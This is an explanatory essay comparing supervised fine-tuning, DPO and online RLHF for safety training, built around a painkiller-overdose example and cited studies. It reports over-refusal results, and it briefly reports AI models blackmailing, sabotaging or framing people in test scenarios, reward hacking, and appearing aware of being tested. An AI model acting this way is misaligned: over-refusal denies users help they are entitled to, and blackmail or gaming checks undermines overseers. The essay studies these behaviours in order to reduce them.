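# Choosing between SFT, DPO and online RLHF for safety alignment when safe reference responses are costly or unavailable

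## Three ways to train a model to respond safely

Safety training changes how a language model replies to dangerous, sensitive or ambiguous requests. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Developers mostly use three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce good answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train it on pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair marked. In online reinforcement learning from human feedback (online RLHF), the model produces its own answers during training, a reward signal scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

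Developers often run the methods in sequence. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant model, first with SFT on answers that contractors had written, then with reinforcement learning on the contractors' judgements of the model's own answers (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). So developers usually have to decide which methods to put the most effort into. That decision is hard when they have no cheap supply of reference responses, meaning answers they trust as safe and appropriate enough to use as training targets.

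### What safety training changes

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different replies. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

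$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that selects actions. The model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible replies. Safety training changes these probabilities but rarely reduces the probability of a bad reply to zero. If training cuts the probability of a dangerous reply from one in ten to one in a hundred thousand, a service that receives the question a million times a day will still produce that reply about ten times daily.

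Developers want a model to give three kinds of reply less often. Harmful compliance gives a user the means to hurt someone. Over-refusal refuses a harmless request. Poor handling of a sensitive request is harder to define. It covers replies that are cold, alarming, evasive or far too detailed for a person in difficulty, even though they neither provide anything dangerous nor refuse.

A model can be too permissive and too strict at the same time. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two prompts that asked for the same calculations about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The model answered one in full and refused the other outright, which was worded slightly more suspiciously. OpenAI had trained o3 to either comply or refuse based on the prompt's apparent intent.

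Developers also measure these faults separately. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) has separate results for harmful requests, benign requests, and conversations about suicide and self-harm. These results can move in different directions, so a single safety score would hide most of the differences. For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal but some regressions in discussions of suicide and self-harm. Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused benign requests, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5's replies longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts.

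### One question, and a written answer to it

Suppose a user asks only how many tablets of a common painkiller would be dangerous. The same question could come from a parent who has found an open packet beside a toddler, a nursing student, someone with a toothache who has lost count of the day's doses, or someone thinking about suicide. A reply that gives only a harmful quantity is harmful compliance if the user is suicidal. A bare refusal fails the parent, who needs to hear at once that the child may need urgent care. A page of toxicology with a crisis number at the bottom helps hardly any of these users.

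For SFT someone has to write the answer. A demonstration might read like this (an illustration, which a clinician would want to check before any real use):

> Taking more than the packet says can cause serious harm, even before you feel ill. If you or someone else has already taken more than that, it's important to call emergency services or a poisons helpline now. Can I ask what's behind the question? If you're thinking about hurting yourself, you can tell me, and a crisis line can connect you with a person right away. If the normal dose isn't helping your pain, a pharmacist can tell you what is safe to try next.

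SFT then adjusts the parameters so that this text becomes more probable. With $D$ as the set of prompts and reference responses $y^*$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the data. A token of the reference response that the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token that it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6, so the largest corrections go to the places where the model would have written something else. The formula contains only the answer that the writer supplied. Nothing in it marks the bare refusal as a lesser fault than the lethal quantity. Both simply lose probability as the demonstration gains it.

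### Pairs, and the reward model that learns from them

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. For the painkiller question, response A might decline to discuss quantities and give the number of a crisis line, while response B might state a dangerous amount for an average adult and suggest seeing a doctor about persistent pain. An annotator who prioritizes safety would mark A as better.

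Response A is not a good answer, because it doesn't help the parent or the person with toothache. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert stresses that the chosen response in a pair often isn't correct in an absolute sense, only better than the alternative. A model can learn from a well-labelled pair even when both responses are wrong. But a developer who used response A alone as an SFT target would be training the model to refuse.

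The label also depends on what annotators are told to prioritize. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. An annotator following the training-data instruction could reasonably pick response B.

To turn pairs into something that can score any response, developers train a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number. The standard assumption, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to choices. It takes the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ (the "winner") to $y_l$ (the "loser") to be

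$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues fixed it by shifting the scores until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The model also treats disagreement between annotators as noise in their reports of a single shared preference. If two annotators in three prefer response A, the best-fitting gap is $\log 2$, about 0.69, in A's favour.

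### Scoring rules and the price of drift

Online RLHF needs a score for every answer the model produces during training. The score can come from a reward model or from another AI model that applies a written rule, which is called AI feedback. For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead, but this doesn't work for the painkiller reply.

A rule could be modelled on OpenAI's safe-completion training, in which Yuan and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, then multiply the two scores. Helpfulness can be direct, when the answer does what the user asked, or indirect, when it offers a sound alternative or a well-explained refusal. For the painkiller question, such a rule might give a safety score of 0 to any reply that states a harmful quantity, and award helpfulness for urging immediate help if someone has already taken too much, asking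 about the user's situation, and pointing to a pharmacist or a crisis line. The demonstration above might then earn 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 and response A 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. Response B would earn 0 × 0.9 = 0, however useful it is to the nursing student. Multiplying prevents helpfulness from making up for an unsafe answer, whereas a plain average would give response B 0.45, not far below response A's 0.65.

Clinicians have built more specialised rules. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tests one of them, VERA-MH, which sorts a chatbot's behaviour towards a possibly suicidal user into bands such as best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, and high potential for harm. Sharing information about possible suicide methods was among the reasons for the worst rating. The study compared ratings from an AI judge, GPT-4o, with clinicians' ratings. In 61 of 1,350 comparisons,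 or 4.5%, the judge chose a milder band where a clinician had seen high potential for harm. The share of dangerous cases it missed is much larger than 4.5%, because only about a fifth of all its ratings were in the high-harm band.

No scorer is reliable everywhere, and a model that trains hard against one drifts towards whatever text the scorer overrates. The usual guard is a KL penalty (KL for Kullback-Leibler, after the two statisticians who defined the measure). Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the model in training for moving its output distribution away from it. The objective is expected reward minus $\beta$ times KL:

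$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The KL term is the average, over the model's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. Suppose the reference model has only two replies to the painkiller question, the bare refusal (reward 0.3, probability 0.95) and the demonstration (reward 0.9, probability 0.05). Moving to an even split raises the expected reward from 0.33 to 0.60 and produces a KL of 0.83. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.083, which is less than the gain in reward, so the move raises the objective. With $\beta$ at 1, the penalty is 0.83, about three times the gain, so the model does better to stay near the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and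 colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops the output from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty also tends to preserve the reference model's habits, including bad ones.

DPO aims at the same objective but trains the language model directly on the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward-model loss can be rewritten as a loss on the language model itself. For each pair, the update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with both measured relative to the reference model. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. For the painkiller pair, training raises the probability of A relative to B without generating or scoring any new replies.

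### What each method consumes

| | SFT | DPO (basic form) | Online RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes, each with an answer | Yes, each with a pair | Yes; prompts alone are enough once a scorer exists |
| Written answers | Yes, they are the whole signal | Not required; a model can generate both responses | Not required, though most pipelines start from an SFT model |
| Preference pairs | None | Yes, they are the whole signal | Only to train a reward model |
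| Scorer during training | None | None | Yes, for every sampled answer |
| Fresh samples during training | None | None | Yes, throughout |
| Models held in memory | One | Two: the model in training and the reference model | Typically three or four |

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model, and 31,000 without human labels for reinforcement learning. Labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so there were far more comparisons than prompts. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) count the ability to use unlabelled prompts as an advantage of reinforcement learning over DPO. This advantage matters for safety work because a developer may have plenty of distressing questions from users but very few answers that a clinician has approved.

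The four models in the memory row are the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a value function. InstructGPT was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses the value function to predict how well an answer will score, then updates the policy according to whether the answer beat that prediction. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes using the reward model to train both the policy and the value function. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a more recent algorithm, doesn't use a value function. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Counting models overstates the memory needed when the other models are smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues trained language models of up to 175 billion parameters with a reward model of 6 billion, partly to save computation and partly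 because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

### On-policy and off-policy data

The row on fresh samples doesn't show the difference between on-policy and off-policy data, which is central to much of the argument between DPO and online RLHF. Data are on-policy if the current model produced the responses, and off-policy if they came from people, other models, or earlier versions of the same model. A DPO data set may start out on-policy, if the developer samples both responses in each pair from the model about to be trained, but each update then moves the model further from the text in the pairs.

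Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat the distinction between offline and online training as a matter of degree. In their setup, one copy of the model generates responses while another is trained, and the generating copy receives the new parameters every $s$ updates. Training is fully online when $s=1$ and offline when the generating copy never receives new parameters, as in basic DPO. They call values in between semi-online. Iterative DPO is towards the offline end. A developer trains on a whole batch of pairs, samples new responses from the resulting model, has them labelled, and trains again. DPO can run anywhere on this scale because its loss does not depend on where the responses came from, whereas standard GRPO needs samples from the current model.

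In the painkiller pair, Response B comes from a model that still states dangerous quantities. If later training has stopped this and the current model nearly always gives the bare refusal, training on the old pair adds little, because it ranks the refusal above a reply the model hardly ever produces. A pair freshly sampled from the current model would more likely compare the bare refusal with a warmer, more useful answer, which is more relevant to the replies users now receive.

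Not all writers use "on-policy" so strictly. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data call it on-policy if it comes from the current family of models, while in reinforcement learning the term refers to data from the most recent version of the policy. He also says SFT data need not be on-policy, since developers apply it directly to a base model and its loss does not contrast two responses.

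### Three situations behind "no ground truth"

Developers often say that a safety question has no ground truth, meaning no answer to check the model's answer against. They use the phrase for three different problems.

Sometimes good answers are possible but slow to write. A clinician who works with suicidal patients could draft a good reply to the painkiller question, but it would take time, and the developer needs thousands of such replies across many topics. Rafailov and colleagues observe that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Lambert claims more generally that both people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. This difference is called the generation-verification gap. When it is wide, the developer can use pairs and scores in place of written answers.

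In other cases, informed people would write or choose different answers. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 AI-generated mental health responses on eight factors. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about attention deficit disorder. The paper attributes the disagreement to differences in risk tolerance and in views on how directive a model should be, and argues that neither averaging the ratings nor adding more annotators would resolve it.

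That conclusion is probably too strong where raters differ only in severity. The psychiatrists' average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and some of that gap may arise because some of them score more harshly than others. A rater who marks every response down by the same amount still ranks them in the same order, so using comparisons would remove that difference. Comparisons would not resolve a dispute over whether the reply to the painkiller question should ask about suicide outright. One psychiatrist would rank the direct question first and another would rank it last, and collecting more labels would not show the developer which of them to follow. A model trained on a demonstration would learn the view of whoever wrote it, with no record of the disagreement. A reward model would average the two views. With a scoring rule, somebody would at least have to write the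 decision down.

The hardest case is when nobody available can recognise the safe response. Ouyang and colleagues met a mild form of this problem when they asked labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, and asked instead about things visible in the text, such as sexual or violent content or contempt for a protected group. With the painkiller question, an annotator can check that the reply names a helpline but not whether the user rang it. If the safety of a reply depends on what the user does next, demonstrations, preference pairs and scoring rules are all based on guesses, and switching training methods doesn't make those guesses more accurate.

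The word "available" matters in that description because judging a reply may take an expert. A toxicologist may see immediately that a reassuring reply about a mixed overdose is wrong, while a general annotator would mark it as the better of two. This is the first problem, cost, if the developer can hire the toxicologist, and the third problem if not.

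## The case for supervised fine-tuning

A developer who can hire the toxicologist could ask them to compare, grade or write answers. Writing takes the longest, so the case for SFT rests partly on needing few written answers. It also rests on SFT's stable training run and on a target that anyone can read before training starts. The case has grown stronger because AI models can now write most of the demonstrations, and because Google DeepMind found in 2026 that SFT and pretraining together seemed to account for most of the safety behaviour of two Gemini models.

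### How few demonstrations safety may need

Pretraining text includes many examples of people declining, warning and advising. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) hypothesises that a model can comply with harmful requests and still have the knowledge needed to identify them as harmful. If that's right, demonstrations only have to make an existing behaviour more likely, which should take far fewer examples than teaching a new one.

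*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5% of the SFT data and the trained models responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took five safety-trained models that later fine-tuning had damaged and restored their safety by training on a single safety example. They explain this result by proposing that the gradient of the safety loss (the direction in which training moves the parameters) is low-rank, meaning that it lies mostly along a few directions, so one example can provide most of the direction needed to restore safety. But each model had already learned to be safe, so the experiment doesn't show that one example would be enough for a model that never had.

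Both results also mostly concern refusals, which are short and similar. To answer the painkiller question, a model needs to warn, ask and redirect, which it would not learn from a handful of refusals.

### A fixed target that people can read

SFT is stable because its target never moves. Let $z_k$ be the raw score that the model gives to token $k$ before it converts scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss at one position is

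$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = \pi_\theta(k \mid x, y^*_{<t}) - \mathbf{1}[k = y^*_t]$$

The last term is 1 for the token in the demonstration and 0 for every other token. The derivative therefore always lies between −1 and 1, and it shrinks towards zero as the model learns the text. Online RLHF has no such fixed point, because its samples change whenever the model does. In a typical SFT run, described in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) trained a small Brazilian Portuguese model on 291,223 instruction examples, and the loss on held-out text fell at every recorded check, from 1.35 to 1.20. A falling loss only means that the model is imitating the text better, so the text itself still has to be safe.

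Developers can roughly check in advance which stance a dataset will teach. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on one of two public instruction sets. During training, each model answered 550 questions on contested topics, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, was 72.3% neutral on these topics, while Alpaca, a synthetic set, was 67% supportive. The models shifted in the same direction as their data. For the smallest Llama model, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The WildChat shift was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps.

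Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference model) to the SFT models, using two popular preference data sets. They describe the further change in stance as minimal, which slightly understates it, since SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27. They say the change was small because the two responses in a typical public pair differ more in tone and length than in values. To test this, they built pairs whose responses openly disagreed. When the supportive response was preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53, while PPO barely changed it. SFT may therefore have the larger effect on values in ordinary pipelines because the responses in most preference pairs differ little in values, and a developer who wrote better pairs might get a different result.

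### The Gemini experiment

The most direct evidence for SFT comes from *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 research update from Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining and trained them on Gemini's SFT mixture alone. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages, including reinforcement learning (RL).

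| Evaluation | What the model faced | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|
| ODCV | A published benchmark in which agents can break constraints to reach a goal | Constraint violations |
| Alignment dilemmas | Single prompts adapted from Petri, an automated auditing tool | How often the model made the wrong decision, and how often it seemed aware of being in a test |
| Safety | Harmful prompts, and benign prompts that look harmful | Unsafe responses and over-refusal |
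| Reward hacking | A coding task: make an algorithm faster, as timed by a script the model can't edit | Share of attempts in which the model cheated |
| User logs | 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from the free tier of AI Studio, Google's developer site | Unwanted behaviours in the model's thoughts and replies |

AI raters judged the dilemmas, the coding attempts and the user logs, and the team warned that many of the positives in the logs were probably false. Across the evaluations, the SFT-only models and the production models scored similarly, which the team had not expected. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT combined, and that SFT is therefore a good place to intervene. They declined to extend the claim to other model families and said it might not hold for future versions of Gemini.

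One reader of the post asked what counted as SFT, since the term could mean training on ordinary instruction data or any training that uses the same loss, including training on answers that a model gave under a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). Another suggested that Google's post-training team might be bad at safety RL, in which case the experiment would show that its RL was weak and give little evidence of how strong SFT is. The same reader thought that the Petri tests might miss the properties that RL affects. Others asked how the models scored before SFT, and whether the team had used exactly the same data and settings as the production run.

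Without scores for the pretrained models, nobody can say how much of the safety came from SFT and how much was already there. This matters most for how the claim is worded. The team's next update, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, partly answers the question about data by referring to a teacher model behind the SFT responses. If that teacher had been trained with RL, its demonstrations would pass some of the effect of RL on to the new model.

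Results from another company give some support to the objection about weak RL. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) ran harmlessness RL on several versions of a small Claude model at Anthropic. The versions that had received better data beforehand, including careful SFT, stayed ahead throughout, but RL improved alignment further. The Gemini result is good evidence that SFT can bring a model to the safety level of one company's production models, but much weaker evidence that RL has nothing to add.

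### Demonstrations without human writers

The main cost of SFT is the demonstrations, but a developer can have a stronger model write them instead of paying people. Lee and colleagues describe two data sets made this way. For SafeChain, the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the reasoning and the answers. For STAR-1, a larger teacher model wrote answers guided by safety policies, and an AI judge selected the best 1,000.

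The other approach needs no stronger model. The developer asks the model itself to answer under a safety instruction, then removes the instruction before training. ThinkSafe works as follows:

1. The developer collects harmful and benign prompts and freezes a copy of the model.
2. In front of each harmful prompt, the developer puts an instruction stating that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. The frozen copy writes its reasoning and a reply. It answers the benign prompts without any instruction.
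3. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, checks every response. The developer throws away those it labels unsafe.
4. The developer deletes the instruction from the examples that remain, so that each one pairs the original prompt with the reply.
5. The developer runs ordinary SFT on both sets together. The model learns to give unprompted the kind of reply it used to give only when told to.

Most of ThinkSafe's improvement comes from the instruction in step 2. Lee and colleagues also tried filtering without it. They sampled five ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model handles safely 90% of the time passes with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%, while one that it handles safely 20% of the time passes about once in 3,000 tries. The filter therefore discards the prompts on which the model most needs training. On Qwen3-8B, this version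 did not improve safety. The average of three harmful-response rates and one over-refusal rate rose from 19.6% to 21.3%, whereas ThinkSafe lowered it to 4.5%.

Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for using the model's own words. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the frozen model's ordinary answers to a prompt that the classifier accepts, and let $p_{\text{ref}}^+$ be the model's own distribution restricted to those answers. For any target distribution $r$ made up only of accepted answers,

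$$D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = -\log \alpha + D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}^+)$$

The first term is the minimum drift needed to make the model safe. If the classifier accepts a fifth of the answers, it is $\log 5$, about 1.6. The second term is extra drift, and it is zero only when the target consists of the model's own accepted answers in their original proportions. Using another model's answers will usually increase it, and so will the refusal instruction, because it changes which safe answers come up. ThinkSafe therefore causes less drift than training on a teacher's answers only if the instruction's effect is small enough. Lee and colleagues also note that less drift doesn't by itself guarantee a better model.

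In the ThinkSafe paper's tests, the method had the best combined safety score (lower is better) on six of seven models. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where STAR-1 scored 13.6% against ThinkSafe's 19.1%, though STAR-1 lost some reasoning ability. On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe raised the average score on reasoning benchmarks from 76.1% to 78.4%. On the smallest Qwen model, it took about 3 hours including data generation, while online RL with GRPO took 21 hours and ended with a worse safety score (37.0% against 29.7%) but slightly better reasoning.

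Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the training data and judged the harmfulness of the trained models, so part of the gain may come from matching that classifier's labels. The tests also used only single-turn prompts and models of up to 8 billion parameters. ThinkSafe assumes that the model can already generate safe responses, which may not be true of a base model without safety training.

ThinkSafe's instruction would be wrong for the painkiller question because it tells the model to refuse. The model would comply, and the classifier would probably accept the bare refusal as safe. The developer would need an instruction that describes the reply a clinician wants.

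Kutasov and colleagues tried something close to this on a different problem. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved properly in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. Next they generated transcripts using system prompts meant to encourage qualities such as honesty, openness about uncertainty and respect for rules, and deleted those prompts before training. The best of these sets reduced the rate to about 3%. The model behaved properly in both kinds of transcript, but in the second kind it was more likely to explain why.

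Just 3 million tokens of conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas matched the result of 85 million tokens of blackmail-style scenarios, a rate of about 1%. Claude drafted each user's request, improved it, answered it under a guiding system prompt, then rewrote the answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution (its written account of how Claude should behave). When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the final rewrite, the rate was 19%. So a developer with a limited budget would probably do better to revise a few thousand answers than to generate many more.

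### Two studies of small models

Two 2026 studies tried both SFT and DPO for safety in languages other than English. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on 12,077 prompts that people had written in Arabic. For each model they report B, the share of benign prompts it refuses, which should be low, and H, the share of harmful prompts it refuses, which should be high. H does not measure harmful compliance, because an answer that is not an effective refusal may still be harmless. Annotators read 44 such answers to harmful prompts and judged 25 harmful. The others were partial refusals, confused replies and a few safe redirections.

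Training on refusals alone was a disaster. Within 10 to 30 steps, every model was refusing more than 80% of benign prompts. Mixing in helpful answers to benign requests fixed most of this, and the best mixtures for four of the five models contained only 5% refusals. The DPO runs started from these SFT models:

| Model | Before training (B / H) | After mixed SFT (B / H) | After SFT, then DPO (B / H) |
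|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | No direct comparison |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 |

SFT raised H to at least 90% in all five models, but it also at least doubled over-refusal in the Llama and Qwen models. DPO then made three models more permissive and one stricter. Zbib and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the method for each model separately. That conclusion is fair to DPO, because DPO was tested only after SFT and many developers would welcome its effect on Qwen 2.5 7B, where it cut over-refusal by about five points and refusal of harmful prompts by three. The table supports a narrower point in favour of SFT, that its effect on H was predictable, unlike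 DPO's.

Menezes and colleagues got worse results with DPO. They tried it three times, and no attempt changed how their model responded to harmful requests. The model, Manacá-1B, has 1.72 billion parameters and complied with nearly every harmful request after instruction training. Two of the attempts were on an earlier generation of the model and one was on the current generation. The first attempt used pairs written by other sources. The second used the model's own harmful answers as the rejected responses and good refusals as the preferred ones. The third used about 28,400 pairs from one public data set, along with a second public data set.

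In the second attempt, the model ranked the refusal above the harmful answer in practically every training pair, with a margin of 1.03, yet it refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests when it wrote freely. This can happen because the DPO margin is $\beta$ times the change in the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 1.03 means the refusal became about 30,000 times more probable relative to the harmful answer. But if the refusal started out a billion times less probable than the harmful answer, it is still more than 30,000 times less probable after training, and the model will almost never write it.

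SFT raises the probability of the refusal itself, and it worked for Menezes and colleagues after they adjusted the training data. They trained on 1,539 refusals mixed with helpful answers and general instruction data. When general data made up only 10.6% of the mixture, the model refused every harmful request in a small test but also half of the harmless ones. Raising that share to about 48% reduced over-refusal to 23.5%, but the model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. Adding more examples of good answers about crises reduced over-refusal to 11.8%. In the final, larger test, the model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

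Both studies are small, which limits what we can learn from them about frontier models. The largest model had 9 billion parameters. The second DPO run on Manacá lasted 153 steps at a low learning rate, and a longer run or more pairs might have worked. Menezes and colleagues blame the combination of the model's strong tendency to comply and a small data set. In a still smaller study, *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) trained a 350-million-parameter model and counted 48% of its answers as harmless after SFT and 36% after DPO. This result also favors SFT but adds little evidence, because the gap is six answers out of 50 and the DPO model had half as much training.

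### Objections to SFT, and the replies

An SFT data set contains no wrong answers, so it can't show that one fault is worse than another, and refusals alone don't show where refusing should stop. Defenders of SFT reply that the contrast can come from other prompts. Helpful answers to harmless questions fixed this problem in both the Arabic models and Manacá. A demonstration can also include the reasons for its choices, as in Kutasov and colleagues' best data. I think this reply is good for clear-cut requests but weaker for the painkiller question, where a good and a poor answer may differ by one sentence and a preference pair would show the difference directly.

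Finding a suitable training mixture for SFT also takes some searching. For each model, Zbib and colleagues picked a mixture that had reached a 90% refusal rate on harmful prompts, so the steady results in their SFT column partly reflect that selection. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trace another difficulty to the loss. They compared a model's next-token probabilities with and without a safety prompt and found the largest differences in the first ten tokens, where a reply starts to comply or refuse. SFT sums the loss over the whole demonstration without giving those tokens extra weight, so Fu, Yu and colleagues prefer to correct the model on replies it has just written.

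Demonstrations also pass on their writer's faults, including faults that nobody can find in the text. In its work on SFT filters, Google DeepMind trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from an open model's data, and varied which model wrote the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the trained model doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. With the open data set's original answers, both faults largely disappeared. Deleting the 734 examples that mentioned dates had almost no effect on the date confusion, but replacing the answers in those examples with another model's did work.

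This weakens the claim that developers can read the target behaviour in the data. They can see the main behaviour, as with WildChat and Alpaca, but a careful reader could approve every example and still pass on a fault from the teacher. Defenders of SFT reply that good habits transfer in the same way, so the developer should choose a better teacher instead of filtering a bad one's work. Google DeepMind also makes this point, and suggests RL as one way to give the teacher the right behaviour. SFT then saves the developer from repeating the RL, but someone still has to do it once for the teacher.

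The style of the training answers can also harm a model. Lee and colleagues had two reasoning models of similar size write safety data for each other. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning benchmarks after training on the other model's answers. The natural remedy is to train a model on its own answers, which is much of the reason for ThinkSafe.

The hardest objection to SFT to answer is that a model trained to imitate can't be expected to do better than whoever it imitates. While training Llama 2, Meta moved its annotators from writing answers to comparing them, partly because the model's answers were already competitive with theirs. Kutasov and colleagues' results show that this limit is higher than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4 improved after training on advice data it had written itself, because a model given instructions and a chance to rewrite produces better answers than it does by default.

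The process still needs a reliable way to judge which transcripts are better. When Kutasov and colleagues selected transcripts with Anthropic's preference model instead of a prompted judge, the results were worse, apparently because that model judged good behaviour poorly in those scenarios. They also say that their methods don't replace good RL and wouldn't stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. For the painkiller question, SFT could bring a model close to the best reply that a clinician or a well-instructed model can write. If the generation-verification gap is wide, there would be better replies that SFT couldn't reach.

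## The case for direct preference optimisation

With DPO, the toxicologist only has to choose between two replies to the painkiller question, and training updates the model directly on that choice. There is no reward model to train and no need to sample replies during training, so the run resembles SFT with two responses per prompt instead of one.

DPO also has theoretical support. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, the model that minimises the DPO loss also maximises the online RLHF objective. Several of DPO's practical problems arise where these assumptions fail.

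### From the penalised objective to a loss on pairs

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective of online RLHF is a sum over every possible reply:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Now take the reference model, multiply the probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1:

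$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives

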